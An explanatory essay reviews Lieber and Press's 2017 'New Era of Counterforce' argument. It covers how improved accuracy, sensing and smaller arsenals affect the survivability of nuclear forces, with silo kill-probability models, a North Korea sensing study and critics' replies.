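# Lieber and Press's "New Era of Counterforce": Accuracy, Sensing and the Survival of Nuclear Forces

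## What did Lieber and Press claim about nuclear deterrence?

Political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College published *The New Era of Counterforce* in the journal *International Security* in spring 2017. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that the computer revolution had made nuclear weapons much easier to find and destroy before their owners could fire them, and that this would weaken deterrence.

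Deterrence here means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The theory assumes that governments do not attack when they expect to lose more than they gain. Nuclear weapons let even a fairly weak country do terrible damage to a stronger one, so it is hard to think of a gain that would justify attacking a nuclear-armed state. But the threat works only if the victim can still use its weapons after the attack. If a country kept its whole nuclear force at one base, a rival able to destroy that base in a single raid would have little retaliation to fear, and in a tense crisis it might decide to strike while it could. Knowing this, the first country would have a reason to fire first.

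Strategists care about survivability, which is how much of a nuclear force would remain usable after an enemy's first attack. A country has a secure second strike if it can survive such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. Lieber and Press focused mainly on the disarming strike, a first attack meant to destroy so much of an opponent's force that it cannot retaliate effectively. When neither of two rivals can carry one out, strategists call this a stalemate, or mutual assured destruction (MAD).

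### How countries protect their weapons

Military planners have relied on hardening, concealment and redundancy to protect nuclear weapons. Hardening means putting weapons in reinforced structures, such as missile silos, which are underground launch tubes built to withstand the blast, heat and ground shock of a nearby nuclear explosion. Concealment means hiding weapons and moving them around, using submarines in the open ocean and missile-launching vehicles on land. Redundancy means having many weapons, of several types, at many sites. The United States spreads its force across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, so a design flaw in one type, or a successful attack on it, would leave the others.

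Each method has a weakness. A government can hardly hide the construction of a silo, and the silo can't move once an enemy has found it. Mobile launchers and submarines are easy to destroy if an enemy can locate them. Lieber and Press called concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because if a rival learns how to find the hidden weapons, a force can go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight, and its owner may not know. They noted that China appeared to plan to combine the two methods by sending its mobile missiles from their peacetime garrisons to remote protected sites in a crisis. That plan has the benefits of both methods but also their weaknesses, because an attacker might already know the sites or might spot the missiles on the road.

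### The thesis and its limits

The 2017 thesis takes these protections in turn:

- Accuracy weakens hardening. A silo can survive a near miss but not a warhead that explodes very close to it, and better guidance has made near misses much rarer.
- Sensing weakens concealment. Radar satellites, drones and undersea sensors, with fast data links behind them, give a searcher more frequent and more timely views of forces that depend on hiding.
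- Arms reductions weaken redundancy. By the authors' count, the world's nuclear stockpiles had shrunk by about 80 percent since the end of the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

Disarming strikes are therefore more feasible than they were in the later Cold War. Better accuracy, better sensing and smaller arsenals also reinforce one another. Accurate weapons are of little use against a launcher nobody can find, and good sensors are much more useful when there are only a few dozen launchers to look for.

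Lieber and Press built models for two parts of their argument, accuracy and sensing. They gave the third, redundancy, only a sentence in parentheses and a footnote, as Jan Ludvik of Charles University remarked in *Article Review 88* (2017) for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF. Guidance and sensors improve for many reasons, most of them to do with conventional war, but redundancy fell because governments chose to cut their stockpiles, which they could choose to rebuild. This is partly why Lieber and Press came to doubt the wisdom of further arms cuts.

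Lieber and Press cautioned that their figures came from a model and were more informative about a trend than about the exact vulnerability of any one arsenal. The model left out the attacker's skill, the quality of its intelligence and the possibility that the victim would launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives. In a summary for the American Physical Society, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), they wrote that finding concealed forces, "particularly mobile ones, remains a major challenge". They thought sensing probably mattered more than accuracy for the survival of nuclear forces, but found its effect harder to demonstrate with unclassified models.

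Lieber and Press expected some countries' nuclear forces to become more vulnerable than others'. Rich states could "buck these trends" at considerable cost, while weaker ones facing a wealthy and technically advanced enemy would find it increasingly hard to keep their forces safe. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief of May 2017, they described a widening gap in which the strongest countries would have both survivable forces and the means to threaten those of other countries. Countermeasures such as decoys, jammers and anti-satellite weapons would help countries hide their forces, but Lieber and Press expected the countries hunting those forces to do better on balance, because they usually have more money and because many countermeasures fix one weakness by creating another. A submarine that stops communicating, for example, gives away fewer signals but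 becomes easier to cut off from its commanders.

These limits are slightly at odds with the article's stronger sentences. Near the end, Lieber and Press declared that hardening "has been negated", which leaves little room for a rich state to resist the trend by building better silos. The more careful reading is that a rich state can still protect its force as a whole, but can rely much less on hardening to do so.

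### From two great powers to a general trend

The 2017 article revised a much bolder claim. In spring 2006, Lieber and Press published *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* in *Foreign Affairs* and a longer academic version, *The End of MAD?*, in *International Security*. They wrote that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy over both Russia and China, by which they meant the ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces and so escape retaliation.

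Lieber and Press used a computer model to simulate an American surprise attack on Russia, with unclassified formulas that defence analysts had used for decades. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when they assumed that American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, or only 70 percent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 percent more resistant to attack. They cautioned that a real strike would involve many uncertainties and that they were not saying one was likely.

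Much of this result came from the poor state of Russia's forces at the time. Since 2000, Russian ballistic-missile submarines had made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and most of the time all nine were in port. Russia's mobile missiles rarely left their bases. By the figures Lieber and Press used, China had just 18 intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions, unfueled and with their warheads in storage. Lieber and Press judged that the United States already had a first-strike capability against China and would probably keep it for a decade or more.

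*The world is no longer MAD*, by John Monczunski, reports that the articles caused some anger in Moscow, where former prime minister Yegor Gaidar was among those who found the *Foreign Affairs* piece provocative. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected that the model's assumptions determined its outcome, because it assumed that Russia's submarines would be in port and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. Wirtz argued that no American leader would have a motive for such an attack in calm times. A crisis might provide one, but by then Russia would have sent some submarines to sea and dispersed some launchers, and the opportunity would be gone.

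This objection is serious, and Lieber and Press had already accepted part of it. They wrote in *The End of MAD?* that a strike on an alerted Russian force would still probably fail. They replied that great powers do not willingly remain vulnerable to surprise attack, least of all Russia after the German invasion of 1941. They also thought that alerting the force might stop protecting it as Russian crews lost their skills and American tracking improved, but this is a forecast that the model did not test.

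The letter writers also disagreed with Lieber and Press about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp held that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon would deter, because no plausible gain is worth the loss of a major city. Wirtz thought that even a remote possibility of retaliation would stop nearly any leader. If either is right, growing vulnerability hardly matters until a force is almost certain to be wiped out. Lieber and Press replied that Germany, Japan and others had risked far more than one city in the two world wars. They added that in the 1950s the United States planned a massive nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe looked imminent, though it was never certain of escaping retaliation. These examples show that leaders sometimes accept enormous risks. They are weaker evidence about a leader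 who is nearly sure of losing a city within the hour, since the governments of 1914 did not know how destructive their war would be.

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, published in the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in 2016, Lieber and Press shifted their emphasis. They now described Russia as the "hardest case" for a general claim, and wrote that their main message was not about the US-Russian balance as such. They replaced "nuclear primacy" with "strategic primacy", meaning an American effort to defeat enemy nuclear forces by every available means, including missile defence, submarine hunting, cyber operations and conventional strikes. They also stressed that other countries, including Russia, China and Pakistan, could achieve accurate delivery.

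In the 2017 article, Lieber and Press did not repeat the claim that the United States would soon be able to disarm Russia or China. They used North Korea as their worked example for mobile missiles, and warned in a footnote against applying the results directly to Russia and China, which have more territory, bigger arsenals and better defences. They wrote that vulnerability was growing there too, "but not as quickly". One of their accuracy calculations did use a set of 200 silos, roughly the size of Russia's silo force, but Russia also has submarines and mobile launchers, so destroying its silos would not be enough to disarm it.

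In 2006 Lieber and Press based their argument on Russian decay and China's slow modernization, which they acknowledged either government could reverse. In 2017 they based it instead on technology, which does not depend on a rival's neglect. China's later buildup suggests this change was prudent. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), they put China's deployed force at about 350 deliverable warheads, on its way to 700 within a few years, and cited a US Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

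### Why nuclear powers kept competing

The 2017 article became chapter 3, "Escaping Stalemate", of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). Lieber and Press recalled in the acknowledgments that they had framed the book far more narrowly until colleagues at a Chicago workshop persuaded them that it was really a critique of the theory of the nuclear revolution. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, describes this as the dominant theory of nuclear politics and says it took its full form in the 1980s. Its best-known proponents are the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz.

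The theory holds that a country with a secure second strike no longer needs to fear conquest. It therefore does not need to match a rival's arsenal, because its own ability to retaliate does not shrink when the rival builds more. It can also do without allies, and it has little use for buffer zones or foreign bases. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union spent the Cold War racing to build weapons and competing for allies and territory, and nuclear powers still behave in much the same way. Jervis and Waltz knew this and attributed it to leaders who had failed to grasp what nuclear weapons meant. Others added bureaucratic interests and domestic politics as explanations.

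Lieber and Press offered a simpler answer, that "stalemate is reversible". A state whose nuclear force is safe today but may be vulnerable in twenty years has good reason to keep improving it. It also has reason to worry about a rival's economic growth, since a richer rival can spend more on sensors and missiles. Allies become valuable again for their resources and territory. The state may also want counterforce weapons, either to disarm an enemy or to limit the damage if war comes. On this view, Cold War leaders behaved sensibly, and the theorists were too confident that survivability would last once it was achieved. They also argue in the book that stalemate is difficult to reach in the first place, according to a review from Air University Press.

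There is some evidence that leaders thought this way. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the United States could still launch a surprise disarming attack without suffering retaliation. Lieber and Press pointed out that American doctrine moved away from immediate all-out nuclear war in the same years that the United States lost this ability. Austin Long and Brendan Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), found that American intelligence had considerable success tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, so second-strike forces were less safe than most scholars had believed.

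By Lieber and Press's own account, however, the United States spent the decades after the early 1960s looking for a way out of stalemate and did not find one. A follower of Jervis could take this as proof that the effort was wasted. Lieber and Press's argument requires only that escape was possible and that each side feared the other might manage it first. That explains why the two sides competed, but the claim is hard to refute, since almost any arms programme can count as insurance against a future breakthrough.

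The older explanation still has defenders. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that belief in nuclear superiority has distorted American strategy for decades, and re-examines the crises that advocates of superiority cite, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In 2007, Lieber and Press had used that crisis as an example of primacy giving Washington leverage over Moscow. The dispute is about how much an advantage is worth in a crisis, so even if the Stimson Center is right, missile silos would be no safer from attack.

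## If silos can be destroyed, do smaller arsenals become more dangerous?

Lieber and Press measured the decline of hardening with a standard formula. For a warhead that works, the chance of destroying a silo is:

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. Circular error probable (CEP), the usual measure of accuracy, is the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a US Naval Postgraduate School text, gives the formula for errors that follow a bell curve and scatter equally in every direction. When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the target is 50 percent.

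Halving the CEP doubles the ratio of lethal radius to CEP and quadruples its square, which raises the chance of destroying a silo from 50 to 94 percent. A bigger explosion could do the same only by doubling the lethal radius, which takes eight times the yield. As Glaser and Fetter explained in *Counterforce Revisited* (2005), the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its yield. Doubling the yield would raise the chance only from 50 to 67 percent. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) used a related index, yield to the two-thirds power divided by the square of the CEP. He wrote that halving the CEP raises this index eightfold, but his formula gives a fourfold increase, the same as multiplying the yield by eight.

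### From 54 percent to 90 percent

Lieber and Press applied the formula to a typical hardened silo, one built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. By their estimate, the best American land-based warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. For the best submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. These estimates allow for missiles that malfunction, and the usual baseline is that 80 percent of missiles work.

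The land-based figures are easy to check. The 1985 kill probability of 54 percent, at 80 percent reliability, means that a working warhead would destroy its silo about two times in three. New guidance reportedly cut the missile's CEP from 183 to 120 metres, which in the formula raises a working warhead's chance to about 93 percent. Allowing for 80 percent reliability, the overall kill probability becomes 74 percent. The missile and warhead stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from guidance. The 1985 figure also looks fair, since Leitenberg gave 49 percent for a Minuteman warhead against an equally hard silo.

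The Belfer Center policy brief gives the submarine warhead a 90 percent kill probability, while the other two articles give it 80 percent. The brief does not explain the difference, but it probably comes from different assumptions about missile reliability. If 80 percent of missiles work and the kill probability is also 80 percent, nearly every warhead that works destroys its target. Lieber and Press thought the 80 percent reliability baseline was too low and cited evidence that modern missiles work more than 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent reliability, the same warhead has a kill probability of about 90 percent.

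### The 200-silo model

Lieber and Press modelled an attack on 200 silos with two warheads aimed at each. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. At the 1985 figure, each warhead fails 46 percent of the time, so both fail 21 percent of the time and 42 silos survive. In 2018 they wrote that a comparable strike "could destroy every hardened silo". Better accuracy alone would not achieve this, since two warheads that each had a 75 percent chance of destroying their silo would still leave about 12 silos.

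| Attack on 200 silos | Kill probability per warhead | Silos left |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 land-based missile, two warheads per silo | 54% | 42 |
| Land-based missile with new guidance, two per silo | 75% | about 12 |
| Best submarine warhead, 80% reliability, two per silo | 80% | 8 |
| Same warhead, 90% reliability, two per silo | 90% | 2 |
| Same, with failed missiles replaced | not given | 0 |
| Same, no replacement, three per silo | 90% | 0 |
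| Lower-yield submarine warhead with new fuse, two per silo | not given | 1 |

Lieber and Press reported the results in the first row and the last three, and the middle rows are simple arithmetic. To reach zero, they needed the submarine warhead, the higher reliability and either a third warhead for each silo or retargeting. In retargeting, if a missile fails early in its flight, controllers assign its target to a reserve missile. The United States installed equipment for this in the 1990s and early 2000s, though Lieber and Press did not know whether its war plans made full use of it.

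The new fuse matters because higher-yield warheads are scarce. Aiming two at each of 200 silos would take 400, and by the count Lieber and Press cited, the United States had 384 in 2016. It also had 768 lower-yield warheads. The fuse made these useful against silos for the first time by changing the height at which they explode, which partly corrects for errors in flight. For only one of the 200 silos to survive, each warhead would need a kill probability of about 93 percent, which is more than 90 percent reliability allows. That row therefore seems to include retargeting as well.

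The estimate of zero surviving silos is also an average. With three warheads per silo at 90 percent each, a given silo survives one time in a thousand, so the chance that at least one of the 200 silos survives is about 18 percent. This calculation assumes that warheads fail independently. A fault shared by a whole class of missiles would make a large failure more likely, and no country has ever tested this by firing hundreds of missiles at once. Leitenberg, who surveyed more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges, thought that most published estimates of a Soviet attack on American silos greatly exaggerated the losses because they ignored such uncertainties.

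### Fratricide and fallout

For decades, aiming a third warhead at a silo would have added little because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another incoming warhead. Warheads aimed at the same silo must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion may ruin the next warhead. That left time for only two, because six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, the debris forms a dust cloud that can destroy any warhead flying into it. The cloud takes about 20 minutes to settle.

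Accuracy eases the problem because only a miss causes it. If the first warhead hits, it destroys the silo and the dust does not matter. If the attacking missile malfunctions, it normally produces no explosion near the silo, so the next warhead has a clear path. A miss leaves the silo intact under a cloud that protects it from the next warhead, while the silo's own missile can still climb out through the cloud because it is moving slowly. Lieber and Press concluded that misses had "virtually disappeared". This is truer of the submarine warhead than of the land-based one. Their figures imply that misses by the land-based warhead fell from about 26 percent to 6 percent.

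Accuracy could also reduce civilian deaths from an attack. To destroy a silo with a large warhead, the attacker must explode it near the ground, where the fireball draws up debris that drifts downwind as radioactive fallout. A much smaller weapon can destroy the silo from high enough to avoid most of this, but only if it explodes very close to the aim point.

Lieber and Press used unclassified Defense Department software to simulate two ways of attacking five invented sites in North Korea. In the simulation, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the Korean Peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding in the air had the same high chance of destroying the sites, and the death toll was comparable to that of conventional operations as long as the sites were outside cities. Lieber and Press advised scepticism about the exact numbers because winds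 change, but the contrast was large enough to hold in any wind. The simulation did not test whether aircraft could deliver twenty bombs accurately over a defended country.

If this is right, it removes a restraint unrelated to retaliation. A leader who expects a disarming strike to kill millions, perhaps including some in allied or neutral countries, would consider one only in desperate circumstances. Arms-control advocates oppose smaller and more precise nuclear weapons because they fear such weapons are easier to use. A country might respond by moving its weapons into cities, though Lieber and Press thought an enemy could plant sensors there more easily.

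All of these calculations depend on the attacker knowing where the target is. Glaser and Fetter recalled that the United States opened the 2003 Iraq war by dropping four one-ton bombs on a bunker thought to contain Saddam Hussein, and that later inspections reportedly found no underground facility there. In 1991 a huge bombing campaign missed most of Iraq's weapons sites because planners did not know where they were. Silos are much easier to find than bunkers and storage sites, so this requirement matters most for the North Korean case.

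For silos, the more important omission is launch on warning. Lieber and Press assumed that the victim would not launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, put the flight time of a missile from Russia to the United States at about 30 minutes, and from the North Atlantic to Moscow at about 10. If the victim launched within that time, the warheads would hit empty silos. Launch on warning might fail, because submarines can shorten the warning by firing from close range and from unexpected directions. But no attacker could count on that failure, and the zeros in the table depend on it.

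### Who still relies on silos?

The 2018 summary drew several letters from physicists and engineers. Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University wrote that submarines would survive any attack on the land-based missiles. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted the technical point about silos but thought it had little strategic importance. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, and that both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable, which was one reason they also had submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. The United States had faced this problem before, and Leitenberg noted that the Scowcroft commission judged in 1983 that one vulnerable part of the force did not really matter while the others were safe.

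Lieber and Press replied that hardening protects much more than silos. Many nuclear-armed states keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters, store weapons in reinforced bunkers and run their forces from hardened command sites. All would be prime targets in a disarming strike. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* extends the argument to command systems, but its wording is so close to the 2017 article's that it adds little independent support.

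The reply is a good one if the attack is a surprise. In the 2017 model, two warheads aimed at each of 100 mobile-missile shelters left 8 standing even with 1985 technology. The reply is weaker if the attack comes during a crisis, because once the launchers have left their shelters the attacker has to find them, and accuracy no longer decides the outcome. Command sites cannot move, so the reply holds for them in both cases. Carr and MacDonald's count of silo users may also be out of date, since Snyder's *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (2024) examined silos in China as well as Russia and the United States.

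### The case against further cuts

Lieber and Press argued that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilizing, a conclusion many arms-control advocates disliked. Cuts reduce the number of targets an attacker must destroy, while conventional missiles, missile defences, submarine hunting and cyber operations, which nuclear treaties don't limit, keep improving. The Belfer Center brief has a section on this called "Illogic of Nuclear Arms Control". Lieber and Press also wrote that cuts can still save money and calm relations between rivals.

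A smaller silo force is easier to destroy completely if the attacker can still send two warheads at every silo. Suppose each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, so that each silo has a 1 percent chance of surviving. The attacker then has about a 13 percent chance of destroying all of 200 silos, and about a 60 percent chance of destroying all of 50. A treaty that cuts both sides equally also takes warheads from the attacker, so the argument that smaller arsenals are more dangerous depends on the growth of non-nuclear weapons.

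It is uncertain how far conventional weapons can replace nuclear ones. Lieber and Press wrote in 2018 that conventional weapons "can destroy most types of counterforce targets", and Carr and MacDonald objected that this was too broad and unsupported. In 2016, while defending the need for nuclear counterforce weapons, Lieber and Press had themselves stressed the "sizable gap" between the two. They noted that the most powerful conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the weakest American nuclear weapon, so it has to hit a hardened target directly to destroy it. The two statements are compatible, because a weapon can destroy most types of target and still be too unreliable to destroy every missile. But a disarming strike has to destroy nearly every missile, so the 2016 statement weakens the case against cuts.

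Ludvik, however, pointed out that the survival of small nuclear arsenals has always been uncertain, and that stronger enemies have considered attacking them. No past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in such an attack. He credited conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. This record is reassuring, but there have been few such crises, and in none of them could the attacker expect the accuracy and low casualties that Lieber and Press described.

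Lieber and Press also concluded that the United States would gain little by holding back. They argued that it will buy better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, and that these will threaten nuclear forces whether or not the United States intends them to. In 2017 they acknowledged that better counterforce weapons could set off arms races and tempt a threatened country to strike first, and thought the balance would differ from case to case. They still judged that restraint "may limit options without yielding much benefit". Their argument is persuasive for radar satellites and guided missiles, but less so for the new fuse, which has no use in conventional war and could have been left out if the United States had chosen.

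### Von Hippel's reply

Von Hippel accepted that Lieber and Press had identified a serious worry for America's adversaries. His quarrel was with what follows from it.

He argued first that counterforce makes arsenals grow. A few warheads can badly damage a large country, but an attacker needs many to target its missiles, airfields, command centres and weapons plants, and having more warheads has led to longer target lists. The American list for 1959 had 4,609 aim points, 178 of them in Moscow, including factories that made antibiotics and farm equipment.

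He also argued that a country which fears for its missiles has a reason to launch them on warning, and warnings are sometimes false. He cited American false alarms caused by a technician who played a training tape without telling the early-warning centre's staff, and by a faulty computer chip. In 1983 the Soviet system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles rising from the Great Plains. In 1995 Russia mistook a scientific rocket launched from a Norwegian island for a Trident missile. In each case, staff or leaders recognized the alarm as false or ignored it in time. Von Hippel feared that talk of an American first strike would make Moscow more likely to believe the next false alarm, especially when relations were bad. He wanted the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to give up launch on warning.

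The stated purpose of counterforce is to limit the damage an enemy can do. *Nuclear weapons dangers and policy options*, a 2018 article by the physicists Richard Garwin, von Hippel and Steve Fetter, argues that attacking U.S. or Russian missiles is more likely to set off massive retaliation than to prevent it, because both countries keep many vulnerable missiles ready to launch on warning. Garwin had already opposed a plan to make submarine missiles more accurate during the Nixon administration because he feared it would cause instability.

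The silo calculations may still be correct. Launch on warning is the main reason a real attack might fail, but it is also why silo vulnerability is most dangerous in peacetime. The false alarms show that the risk is real, though its size can't be estimated from a handful of cases in which nobody fired.

Lieber and Press answered such criticism by arguing that counterforce weapons would be extremely valuable in a different kind of war, one in which an adversary such as North Korea began to threaten or use nuclear weapons during a conventional conflict. Their 2016 article explained that the leader of a weak state that is losing to the United States can expect prison or death, and may see a limited nuclear strike as the only way to force a halt. For three decades, NATO planned to do much the same if the Soviet Union invaded. Counterforce weapons might persuade such a leader to accept exile instead,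 and would give Washington better options if he refused.

The case for counterforce is strongest against the smallest arsenals. Against Russia, a strike that missed even a few weapons would leave the attacker open to terrible retaliation. In 2005, Glaser and Fetter accepted that the ability to destroy a very small force could strengthen deterrence and limit damage. They expected only a modest benefit, because the United States can already deter such countries, and they warned that in a crisis this ability could encourage accidental attacks by the adversary and unnecessary pre-emption by the United States.

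### The 2023 proposal

By 2023 Lieber and Press were also trying to limit the size of the American arsenal. In their Atlantic Council brief, they proposed that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting enemy civilians with nuclear weapons, which applies even in retaliation for a major Russian or Chinese nuclear attack on the American homeland. They called the ban "a hidden driver of US nuclear force requirements". If the United States may retaliate only against military sites, it needs enough weapons to survive a first strike and still destroy hundreds of hardened targets, far more than it would need to threaten cities. Lieber and Press expected the existing policy to produce a three-way arms race as Russia and China added to their forces.

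This comes close to von Hippel's complaint that counterforce makes arsenals grow, although many of his allies would find the remedy repugnant. It does not amount to giving up counterforce. The brief concerns what the United States must be able to do in retaliation, and Lieber and Press distinguished the choice of targets from the purpose of an attack. A country may strike military sites to punish or coerce an enemy as well as to disarm it.

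Keith Payne (2023) rejected the proposal and defended the traditional U.S. approach of threatening an opponent's military forces and instruments of power without deliberately targeting cities. The idea of deterring war by threatening cities is older than the brief, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024) places the proposal in a school of thought that "has reappeared lately".

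Both sides had predicted something like China's buildup, so it does not settle the argument. Lieber and Press expected countries with vulnerable forces to enlarge them. Von Hippel suggested in 2017 that China was adding missiles, perhaps in response to American missile defences, and warned that this would turn arms reduction from a two-country problem into a much harder three-country problem. A bigger Chinese force restores some of the redundancy that makes a disarming strike difficult. It also adds targets that American planners want to cover, which under present policy gives them a reason to ask for more warheads.

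## Can sensors find mobile missiles and submarines?

A silo stays where its builders put it, but an attacker has to find a mobile launcher or a submarine before accuracy is any use. Lieber and Press listed five trends that they thought were making the search easier:

- Sensors work from more places. Satellites, submarines and piloted aircraft did most of this work in the Cold War. Drones now add to them, in the air and under water, as do unattended sensors on the ground and the seabed. Lieber and Press also counted cyberspying.
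- Sensors pick up more kinds of signal. Some radars can see through foliage, for example, and spectroscopy can identify vapours leaking from a distant facility.
- Sensors watch for longer. Spy planes and early satellites took snapshots as they passed, whereas a drone can loiter near a target and a ground sensor can monitor a road junction for months.
- Images are sharper. The first American spy satellite, Corona, could detect objects as small as 25 feet across. By 2017 commercial satellites had a resolution of one foot.
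- Data travel faster. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane took at least a day to reach analysts, and early satellites had to finish a roll of film and drop it to earth, which could take weeks. Images now arrive in nearly real time.

Lieber and Press expected these trends to be transformative in combination, though not individually, because hunting a launcher involves several tasks and no single sensor does all of them well.

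Lieber and Press use "detection" to mean noticing a possible launcher, usually with a sensor that covers a wide area in little detail. "Identification" means looking more closely to confirm that it is a launcher and find its exact location. Before a war, intelligence agencies can map garrisons, patrol routes and habits to narrow the search. After identifying a launcher, an attacker has to track it until a weapon arrives. Lieber and Press did not treat tracking as a separate task, although a launcher could be 20 kilometres away half an hour after it is identified.

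### The North Korea study

Lieber and Press tested their argument on a hypothetical American-led operation against a small force of North Korean mobile missiles. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse once a war begins. They then digitally mapped North Korea's roads and calculated how much of the road network satellites and drones could see without mountains blocking the view.

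The satellites carry synthetic aperture radar, which produces detailed images at night and through cloud. Until recently it could not image moving vehicles, but new data processing has made this possible. A civilian satellite can search a strip 150 kilometres wide for truck-sized objects. If the strip is centred on a missile base, a launcher needs about two hours to drive out of it. Each satellite makes roughly 2.5 useful passes a day, with an average of about 90 percent of North Korea's roads in view on each pass.

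In their 2018 summary, Lieber and Press reported that American satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour can travel 60 kilometres in that time. The 2017 article says the gap between images could be as short as 24 minutes if allies share their satellites, which cuts the distance to 16 kilometres. If the launcher could drive in any direction, the shorter gap would make the area to search about 14 times smaller.

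Both gaps between passes seem to be averages. Six American satellites making 2.5 passes each would give 15 passes a day, or one every 96 minutes. The passes are not evenly spaced, so crews who knew the orbits could wait for one of the longer gaps and drive from one shelter to the next. Lieber and Press accepted that this was possible but thought 24 minutes left little margin for error. The margin has probably narrowed since, because private companies have put dozens of small radar satellites into orbit. By the study's arithmetic, 100 satellites would give a pass about every six minutes, though a satellite that takes good still images can't necessarily pick out moving vehicles.

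Drones can fill the gaps between satellite passes. Lieber and Press calculated that Global Hawk drones in four orbits, 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory, could watch 54 percent of the roads continuously. The rest were behind mountains or too far away. Stealthy drones in four orbits inside the country could get a view of 84 percent of the roads within five minutes of an alert from another sensor. Together, the two groups could cover 97 percent.

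In 2018 Lieber and Press wrote that existing drones could maintain "persistent observation of the entire road network indefinitely". This goes further than their 2017 results, in which only about half of the network was under constant watch. The stealthy drones were on call, and inspected a suspect vehicle only after something else had spotted it. Keeping the four stealthy orbits filled would take at least 12 drones, even without losses to air defences.

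The percentages describe how much road the sensors could see, not the chance of finding a launcher. Lieber and Press left out optical satellites and ground sensors, which would help the attacker. They also left out much that would help North Korea, such as decoys, launchers parked in tunnels and the ordinary trucks that searchers would have to rule out. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear weapons in East Asia, doubted in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) that the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to the right people in time to act.

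The study put its warning about Russia and China only in a footnote, and Ludvik thought readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile launchers are. Stealthy drones would be much harder to operate over either country. Long and Green suggested in 2015 that the drones might avoid the dense defences on China's coast by flying in from Afghanistan, but American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

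### Why a disarming strike needs nearly every launcher

Even 97 percent coverage may be too little. Lieber and Press wrote in 2018 that a 90 percent effective strike would still be a failure. If a country has 50 launchers on patrol and the attacker has an equal and independent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is that probability raised to the power of 50.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number missed out of 50 | Chance of finding all 50 | Chance of finding all of a force of 10 |
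|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | 99% |

The attacker has to identify, track and hit each target as well as detect it. If each of these four steps works 99 percent of the time, the chance of destroying all 50 targets is only about 13 percent. A force of ten would be much easier to destroy, which fits Lieber and Press's view that the weakest nuclear powers have the most to fear.

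In practice, the chances of finding each launcher would not be independent. An attacker who finds one by breaking the force's radio codes will probably find others the same way. If one crew is hiding in a tunnel the attacker has never noticed, its neighbours may be in there too. This correlation makes complete success more likely, but also makes failure much worse. In the extreme case, a 95 percent chance per launcher becomes a 95 percent chance of finding all 50 and a 5 percent chance of finding none, while the average number missed is still 2.5. A leader considering an attack could not reliably learn beforehand which outcome to expect.

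### Countermeasures and decoys

Carr and MacDonald expected sensors to improve, but objected that Lieber and Press had listed only trends that favour the searcher. They argued that ways of defeating sensors will improve too. Networked sensors may become more vulnerable to electronic warfare, and anti-satellite weapons will get better. Without a comparison of the two sets of trends, Carr and MacDonald saw no reason to think that searchers would gain the advantage.

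Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures could work, but replied that hiding has become much harder. A few decades ago an enemy had few ways to watch a large area deep inside another country. Now a launcher crew has to time its movements around radar satellites, deal with ground sensors, and anticipate every other method an enemy might use. Keeping off coastal roads defeats drones that fly offshore, but it packs the launchers into a smaller area inland. Extra guards around a site may show the enemy that something valuable is there.

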